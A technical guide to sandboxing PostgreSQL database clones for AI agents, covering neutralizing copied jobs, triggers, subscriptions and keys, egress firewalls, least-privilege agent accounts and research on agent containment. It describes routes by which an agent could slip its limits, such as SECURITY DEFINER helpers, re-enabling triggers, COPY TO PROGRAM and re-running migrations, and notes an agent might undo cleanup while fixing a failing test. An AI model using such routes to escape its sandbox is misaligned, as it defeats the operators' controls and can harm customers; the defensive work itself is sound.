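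Administrators have run into milder versions of this problem. In *Database restore*, an Odoo user who was moving a server from Linux to Windows found the restored database neutralized and was advised to restore it again without the neutralize option. SQLServerCentral's *It May Be Necessary Re-enable Service Broker After Baremetal Restore* describes Database Mail failing after a restore until an administrator turns Service Broker back on. Genpact's *Database Broker is Disabled* reports errors in the company's workflow software for the same reason.

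Leaving external actions off by mistake is usually easier to repair than leaving them on. If email is off, messages can often wait in a queue until someone turns it on, but nobody can recall 40,000 emails that have already been sent. Even in a real recovery, a short pause gives staff time to cancel tasks that production finished after the backup. The delay is still a drawback, especially for a system that sends urgent alerts.

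Recovery and testing also require different methods. Snowflake's suspended tables keep their definitions, so an administrator can resume them after a recovery. Odoo's payment script erases the credentials, which is better for an agent's clone. After a recovery, however, someone has to find and re-enter them.

A reply in *Deneutralizing a production database after restore in Odoo.sh* explains how to delete the record that marks an Odoo database as neutralized and how to hide the banner. Those steps make the database look live again, so users can easily overlook that an erased payment credential is still missing.

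The safest design is to make users specify what the copy is for when they run the restore command. If the command needs a default, it should suit the most common use. A team may make thousands of test clones for every recovery, so a cloning command should switch off external actions unless the user overrides it. A disaster-recovery command can reasonably leave them on by default, provided that nobody also uses it to make clones for agents.

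The team also has to decide whether to neutralize the backup or the restored copy. A commenter in *Create a neutralized database backup* prefers to do it during the import, because this doesn't interfere with existing production backups. But the live keys then reach the test server before the script removes them. Neutralizing a temporary copy and backing that up keeps the keys off the test server, but the team still needs a separate, unmodified backup for recovery.

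## What to configure before an agent may write freely

PostgreSQL has no restore command that asks what a copy is for, so a team that gives clones to agents has to build that choice into its own cloning script. For an agent's clone, the script should do the following, in this order:

1. Block the clone's outgoing traffic before the server first starts. All the later work takes time, and the block protects other systems meanwhile.
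2. Start the server with its job scheduler and replication workers off. Copied jobs and subscriptions then do nothing while someone examines them.
3. List everything in the clone that can act. The lists come from the running database, so this can't happen any earlier.
4. Neutralize what the lists contain.
5. Replace the secrets. Changing a row can fire a trigger, so the triggers have to be off by then.
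6. Create the agent's account, without the right to log in.
7. Verify that nothing gets out and that the account has no more rights than it should.
8. Let the account log in.

If the script creates the agent's account last, the agent can't connect when the script stops halfway. This is much better than creating the account early and then failing before the script reaches the webhooks.

### What happens if cleanup starts late

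Cleaning the clone immediately after a normal start may be too late, because the cleanup script can't log in until the server accepts connections, and by then the server's background workers are starting too.

Suppose the shop hosts its own PostgreSQL server, and a job inside it runs every minute to email customers who haven't paid. The team makes a physical clone from last night's backup. Since that backup, production has sent 300 reminders that are still listed as due in the clone.

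| Time | What happens on the clone |
|---|---|
| 10:00:57 | PostgreSQL accepts connections and starts its background workers |
| 10:00:58 | The subscription's worker asks the warehouse for production's replication slot |
| 10:01:00 | pg_cron starts the reminder job, which adds 300 requests to pg_net's queue |
| 10:01:01 | pg_net starts sending the first 200 |
| 10:01:03 | The cleanup script logs in |
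| 10:01:04 | The script deactivates the job |

By 10:01:04, up to 200 customers may have received a second reminder, and the rest will soon get one unless the script also empties the queue. A faster script would make duplicates less likely but couldn't rule them out, because it would have had only one second if the server had started at 10:00:59.

### Starting the shop's clone

Besides the reminder job, the shop's clone has a webhook trigger on the orders table, the `stock_feed` subscription, the `warehouse` foreign server and the email service's key in a table called `settings`. The team puts the clone on a machine of its own and starts it with one command:

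```
nft -f /etc/clone-egress.nft && pg_ctl start -D /srv/clone \
  -o "-c cron.launch_active_jobs=off \
      -c max_logical_replication_workers=0 \
      -c archive_mode=off"
```

The first part loads the firewall rules, and the `&&` keeps PostgreSQL from starting if they fail to load. The next two settings keep pg_cron's jobs and the subscription from running. The last one keeps the clone from archiving its write-ahead log. Production may save its own log to a backup archive, and a clone with the same settings can add its files to that archive.

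The start command is a safer place for these settings than `postgresql.conf`. PostgreSQL also reads `postgresql.auto.conf`, which contains changes made with `ALTER SYSTEM` and overrides `postgresql.conf`. A physical copy includes that file, so an old production setting could switch the jobs back on. Settings in the start command override both files, and reloading the configuration doesn't change them. The team should also put these settings in the machine's service definition so they still apply after a reboot.

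### Finding what can act

A superuser then runs these queries. Each trigger or foreign server belongs to a single database, so the team has to repeat the queries for them in every database on the server.

```sql
-- scheduled jobs, in the database that contains pg_cron
select jobid, schedule, command, username, active from cron.job;

-- triggers that people created, and the functions they run
select tgrelid::regclass, tgname, tgenabled, tgfoid::regprocedure
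from pg_trigger where not tgisinternal;

-- subscriptions, in all databases
select subname, subenabled, subslotname from pg_subscription;

-- foreign servers, and the accounts that have logins for them
select s.srvname, s.srvoptions, m.usename
from pg_foreign_server s
left join pg_user_mappings m on m.srvid = s.oid;

-- credentials in the shop's settings table
select name from settings where name ~* 'key|token|secret|password';
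```

The trigger query doesn't include event triggers, which PostgreSQL keeps in `pg_event_trigger`. These fire when someone changes a table's definition or, in recent versions, logs in, so an agent that runs migrations will fire them often.

Another query searches the code of functions and procedures for common ways out of the database:

```sql
select p.oid::regprocedure, p.proowner::regrole, p.prosecdef
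from pg_proc p
where p.prokind in ('f', 'p')
  and p.pronamespace <> 'pg_catalog'::regnamespace
  and pg_get_functiondef(p.oid) ~* 'http|dblink|lambda|program';
```

It uses `pg_get_functiondef` because the more obvious column, `prosrc`, doesn't contain the text of functions written in PostgreSQL's newer `BEGIN ATOMIC` style.

The team should save the results before removing anything, so that it has a record of production's jobs and triggers if a test later needs one.

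### Neutralizing it

The following statements neutralize the shop's job, webhook, subscription and foreign server, then replace the key:

```sql
select cron.unschedule(jobid) from cron.job;
truncate cron.job_run_details;

alter table orders disable trigger order_shipped;

alter subscription stock_feed disable;
alter subscription stock_feed set (slot_name = none);
drop subscription stock_feed;

alter server warehouse options (set host '10.0.9.21');
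alter user mapping for app server warehouse
  options (set user 'test_writer', set password 'example-test');

update settings set value = 'example-test-key'
where name = 'email_api_key';
vacuum full settings;
```

The `truncate` removes pg_cron's log of old commands, which may contain keys. The subscription commands run in this order so that the clone doesn't drop production's replication slot. The firewall also protects production's slots if a table copy is unfinished. The new host for `warehouse` is a test database with invented reservations.

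The final `vacuum full` removes the old versions of changed rows, which PostgreSQL doesn't erase immediately. Only a superuser can read these old versions directly, using tools such as pageinspect. Supabase warns customers against using such tools to restore deleted rows. The old key may also remain in the clone's write-ahead log for a while, which is another reason to keep the agent away from the server's files.

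Searching by name misses a key in a column called `value` or `notes`. It is more reliable to search for the keys themselves. The team lists its live keys in a file, one per line, and searches a full export of the clone:

```
pg_dump shop | grep -c -F -f live-keys.txt
```

This prints the number of lines that contain a live key, which should be 0. The export includes function text, trigger arguments, stored logins and ordinary rows. The search will miss keys that are encrypted, missing from the list, or stored in tables that some extensions keep out of exports. The team should run it from an administrator's machine, because an agent that found the file could use the keys in it.

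### What the queries miss

A function can build an address while it runs. For example, it might join `'https://'` to a host name from one table and a path from another. The search for `http` would find this function but not the address it contacts. Some code avoids the search altogether:

```sql
execute (select command from actions where id = 7);
```

This line runs whatever SQL is in row 7. The search would have to cover the data in `actions` as well as the function's code, and another function might not write that row until after the agent has started.

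Functions in unrestricted languages such as PL/Python can open network connections with ordinary code that may contain none of the search terms. Compiled extensions can do the same, and their code isn't stored in the database. The `backend_type` column of `pg_stat_activity` shows which background workers are running, but a worker that wakes once a day looks idle between runs.

The lists are still worth making because the team can use them to fix the known routes so that tests behave sensibly. But the team can't be sure the lists are complete, so the firewall has to stop whatever they miss.

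### The agent's account

The agent should get a new account with no superuser rights and no membership in the accounts that production uses:

```sql
create role agent nologin;
grant usage, create on schema public to agent;
alter table orders owner to agent;  -- repeat for each application table
revoke execute on all functions in schema net from public;
```

Owning the tables lets the agent change their structure, which ordinary write permission doesn't allow. The agent shouldn't own the database itself. `REASSIGN OWNED` transfers everything one account owns to another, so using it to transfer the tables could also give the agent the database and the foreign servers.

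For each dangerous action, the following table lists the right that allows it and a harmless statement that should fail with a permission error when the agent's account runs it. The table omits superuser rights, which allow all of these actions.

| Action | Right the agent must not have | Statement that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Create an extension | `CREATE` on the database | `create extension hstore;` |
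| Create a subscription | Membership in `pg_create_subscription` | `create subscription probe connection '' publication p with (connect = false);` |
| Create a foreign server | `USAGE` on a foreign data wrapper | `create server probe foreign data wrapper postgres_fdw;` |
| Schedule a job | `USAGE` on the `cron` schema | `select cron.schedule('probe', '0 0 1 1 *', 'select 1');` |
| Send an HTTP request | `EXECUTE` on the extension's functions | `select net.http_get('http://10.0.9.20/');` |
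| Run a program on the server | Membership in `pg_execute_server_program` | `copy (select 1) to program 'true';` |

If the clone has the http extension, dblink or aws_lambda, the team has to revoke the right to run their functions as well.

These limits don't apply inside `SECURITY DEFINER` functions, which run with their owners' rights. Suppose an administrator once wrote a helper called `run_sql(text)`, which runs any statement as a superuser. Unless someone has revoked the default permission, the agent can call `select run_sql('...')` with a command that schedules a job, and every row of the table above becomes irrelevant. This query lists such functions:

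```sql
select oid::regprocedure, proowner::regrole
from pg_proc
where prosecdef and pronamespace <> 'pg_catalog'::regnamespace;
```

Revoking the right to run the function, from `PUBLIC` as well as the agent, is enough for a helper like `run_sql`. It isn't enough for a trigger function, because PostgreSQL doesn't check that right when a trigger fires. As the owner of the orders table, the agent can also turn the `order_shipped` trigger back on. If the trigger's function runs with a superuser's rights, the next update sends the webhook. The team can prevent this by making the function run with the agent's rights:

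```sql
alter function notify_shipped() security invoker;
```

The update then fails with a permission error instead.

An agent with wide rights can undo the cleanup while trying to fix a problem. If a test fails because the reminder job is missing, the agent might find the migration that schedules the job and run it again. An agent with superuser rights could also reinstall an extension or use `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` to run `curl` on the server.

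In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) argues that a rule an agent can ignore isn't a control. Consort is a Databricks framework in which agents write code and test it on database branches. An ordinary program that the agents can't edit creates the branches and controls when work may continue. By the same reasoning, an agent working on a clone shouldn't be able to change the cloning script, the firewall or the administrator's login.

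### Controlling outgoing traffic

The firewall file for the shop's clone can be short:

```
table inet clone_egress {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop;
    oifname "lo" accept
    ct state established,related accept
    ip daddr { 10.0.9.20, 10.0.9.21 } tcp dport { 443, 5432 } accept
    log prefix "clone-egress "
  }
}
```

The firewall drops all outgoing traffic unless a rule accepts it. The rules accept connections within the machine, replies to people who have connected to the clone, and traffic to the addresses of the test HTTP receiver and the warehouse stand-in. The last line logs everything else before the firewall drops it.

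The rule that allows connections within the machine is safe only if production runs on a different machine. Otherwise, a copied job that connects to `localhost` could still reach production's port.

The list of allowed addresses should contain only systems that can't forward requests elsewhere. This excludes general web proxies and any "test" service that forwards some of its requests to the real one. In a cloud, the list should also leave out the metadata address, because a program can often use it to get temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account.

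Rules on incoming connections don't stop side effects such as emails, because they control only who may connect to the clone. When a trigger sends an email, the clone opens the connection itself, and firewalls normally let the email service's replies back in over that connection. Neon's IP Allow feature, for example, can keep strangers out of a clone full of customer data by limiting which addresses can connect to it, but it doesn't stop the clone from contacting customers.

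In 2026, AI laboratories including Anthropic reported that models in misconfigured tests had reached real organizations. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a network setting works just because someone intended it to. The agent's shell and browser need their own limits, since the clone's firewall doesn't cover them.

### Verifying the clone

The team should try to send something harmless and confirm that it doesn't arrive. It needs a small web server outside the clone's network, here at 203.0.113.10. An administrator sends a marker request from the clone:

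```sql
select net.http_post(
  url := 'http://203.0.113.10/marker',
  body := '{"clone": "test-17"}'::jsonb);
```

After about ten seconds, the administrator checks the result:

```sql
select status_code, timed_out, error_msg
from net._http_response order by created desc limit 1;
```

The row should show a timeout or error but no status code, and the web server's log should contain no request. If no row appears, pg_net's worker may not be running, so the firewall hasn't been tested.

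The same request should then succeed from another machine, to rule out that the clone's request failed only because the web server was down. The marker should also use a numeric address, because a request to a host name can fail when the firewall blocks name lookups, even if the firewall would have allowed the connection itself.

One HTTP request tests only one port. The administrator should also try to reach the marker machine on the ports for PostgreSQL and email, since firewalls sometimes block web traffic but leave other ports open.

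Next, the administrator uses `SET SESSION AUTHORIZATION agent` to run the statements in the permissions table as the agent. Each statement should run in its own transaction that ends with a rollback, so that any statement that unexpectedly succeeds is undone.

The firewall's log is the best place to find what the queries missed. It should contain only the marker attempts. If it also contains attempts to reach an unknown address at exactly 10:05:00 and 10:10:00, something on the clone is still running every five minutes. The address and timing usually make it easy to identify.

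The team should watch the log for at least one full period of every schedule. If production's most frequent job runs every five minutes, watching for two minutes proves little. A nightly job requires a full day, which is impractical for a clone that an agent needs for an hour. The team can do the long check once, on a clone made with the same script and left running overnight, and do only the short check on each new clone. It should repeat the long check whenever someone adds a job or an extension to production.

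Even a full day doesn't cover a monthly job such as payroll. For rare jobs, an administrator can take a separate clone with the same firewall, run each job's command by hand and read the log. Some commands will fail because the firewall blocks their connections, and the failures show where they tried to connect.

### After every reset or refresh

Refreshing a clone replaces its contents with production's current data. This brings back the reminder job, the webhook and the live keys, and may bring back the subscription. Last week's marker test was run on the old contents, so its results no longer apply.

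A refresh should therefore repeat the whole procedure, starting with the firewall. The agent's account exists only on the clone, so a full physical refresh removes it, and the agent can't log in until the script creates it again. If the team adds the account to production to save time, the agent's login will be valid as soon as the refreshed clone starts, and possibly on production as well.

This matters more when a framework creates branches automatically. Consort creates a new branch for each unit of work and can run several experiments in parallel, each on its own branch. People won't reliably clean 30 branches a day by hand, so the command that creates each branch has to clean it too.

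### What different hosts allow

A team that runs its own server can do everything described so far. Customers of hosting services can't always, and the missing controls differ:

| | Self-hosted PostgreSQL | Supabase restore | Neon branch | Amazon Aurora clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer change settings before the first start? | Yes | No | Only some | Yes, with a separate parameter group |
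| Can copied jobs be off from the start? | Yes | No | Not reliably | Yes, without pg_cron in the preload list |
| Can copied subscriptions be off from the start? | Yes | No | Yes, Neon drops them | Probably, with a parameter |
| Can the customer block outgoing traffic? | Yes | The restore guide offers no way | IP Allow covers only incoming traffic | Yes, with network rules |
| Where can the customer see attempts to get out? | In the firewall's log | Mainly in the receiving services' logs | Mainly in the receiving services' logs | In the network's flow logs |
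| Can the agent have a limited account? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone creates it with SQL | Yes |

Aurora comes closest to a self-hosted server. AWS's *Cross-VPC cloning with Amazon Aurora* describes how to put a clone in a different private network from the original, with different access controls. AWS also suggests using clones to test changes to parameter groups, which contain the server's settings. With AWS's command-line tool, a customer creates the cloned cluster and then adds a server to it with a separate command, so the network rules and parameters can be in place before PostgreSQL runs. The customer has to write rules to restrict outgoing traffic, though, because a new AWS security group normally allows all of it.

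If the agent's account is created through Neon's console, command-line tool or API, Neon adds it to `neon_superuser`, a powerful group whose rights include replicating data. An account created with SQL doesn't get that right by default.

Even without access to pg_cron's master switch, Neon's customers may be able to stop the copied jobs on a branch by setting `cron.database_name` to a database that contains no jobs and restarting the branch's compute. The scheduler should then ignore the copied jobs, though they can still run before the restart. Neon doesn't describe this use of the setting, so a team should test it first.

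A Supabase restore is the hardest to make safe. If the source project has jobs or webhooks that matter, a logical copy on a server the team controls, behind its own firewall, is a better choice. Supabase's restore is fine for a project without job or webhook extensions, or for recovering lost rows after someone has accepted that the jobs will run.

### What research on agents and branches covers

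Recent research on database branches for agents has focused mostly on how quickly a system can create and discard them. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. It calls for "multi-world isolation", in which branches don't affect one another, but applies this idea to the data in the branches, not to emails or payments.

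*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well several systems, including Neon, handle agents that create many branches. It measures time, delay and storage, but not whether a branch affects anything outside the database. In one scenario, an agent creates 1,000 branches and simulates 30 days of orders in each, and low stock triggers a replenishment. In the benchmark, this changes only rows. On clones of a real shop's database, the same trigger might send orders to a supplier from all 1,000 branches. At the time of the test, Neon allowed only about 20 branches to be live at once, which would have slowed these orders but not prevented them.

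*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) calls database branching "necessary but not sufficient" because agents also use files, running programs and external services. It proposes that external services offer versioned interfaces, or that a system imitate those services by replaying old responses or using a model of how they behave. These are still research directions, so the closest things a team can use today are test modes and stand-ins.

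The same work tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could tell when a database query broke a very simple rule about the data, such as a limit on an average. They scored 0.4 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The test used 13 queries, and newer models may do better. But an ordinary database check can enforce such a rule every time, so there is little reason to rely on the model's judgment.

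Other researchers propose delaying external actions until a person or an automated check has approved the whole task. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents branches for files and acknowledges that discarding a branch doesn't undo network traffic. It suggests holding these actions until the agent commits its work, but the prototype doesn't do this.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls, applies local changes to a temporary copy and queues outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. In 45 risky tasks, the system stopped every forbidden action before it took effect, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14.

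Cordon would probably have caught an agent that copied a Stripe key into `curl`, but it may not have helped with the shop's webhook. There, the agent's tool call is an ordinary `UPDATE` on a clone, which looks like a local change, and the email request starts inside the database. A copied job doesn't involve a tool call.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and states that it holds back irreversible actions only if someone has classified them correctly. Someone who doesn't know about the trigger will classify the update as reversible. These systems therefore work best together with a neutralized clone.

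Work on undoing an agent's actions is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. It notes that external effects often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own the systems it changed.

### Minimum conditions for free writing

Writing freely means that the agent can commit any change its account permits without asking anyone. A team can allow this if the clone meets all five conditions in the table below. If it doesn't, some of the agent's work still needs a person's approval:

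| Condition | What needs approval if it isn't met |
|---|---|
| The clone can reach only the addresses on a short list | Every committed write to a table with triggers, every write through a foreign table, every migration, and every call to a function that nobody has read |
| The copied jobs and subscriptions are gone | Changes to any table that a remaining job reads, and any command that enables, changes or drops a subscription |
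| The clone contains no live credentials | All access, including reading |
| The agent's account fails every statement in the permissions table | Creating or changing extensions, servers, subscriptions, jobs, triggers and functions |
| Someone has verified the clone since its last refresh | All writes |

Live credentials have the strictest rule because approving the agent's SQL doesn't control what it does with a key it has already read.

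If several conditions are unmet, the restrictions for each one apply together. On a fresh Supabase restore with working webhooks and live keys, for example, almost everything would need approval, and making a better clone would be quicker.

Before approving the agent's SQL, the reviewer also needs to see the list of triggers on the table, the code they run and the number of rows the statement will change. The shop's original accident began with a statement that changed "sent" to "shipped", and most reviewers would have approved it from the SQL alone.
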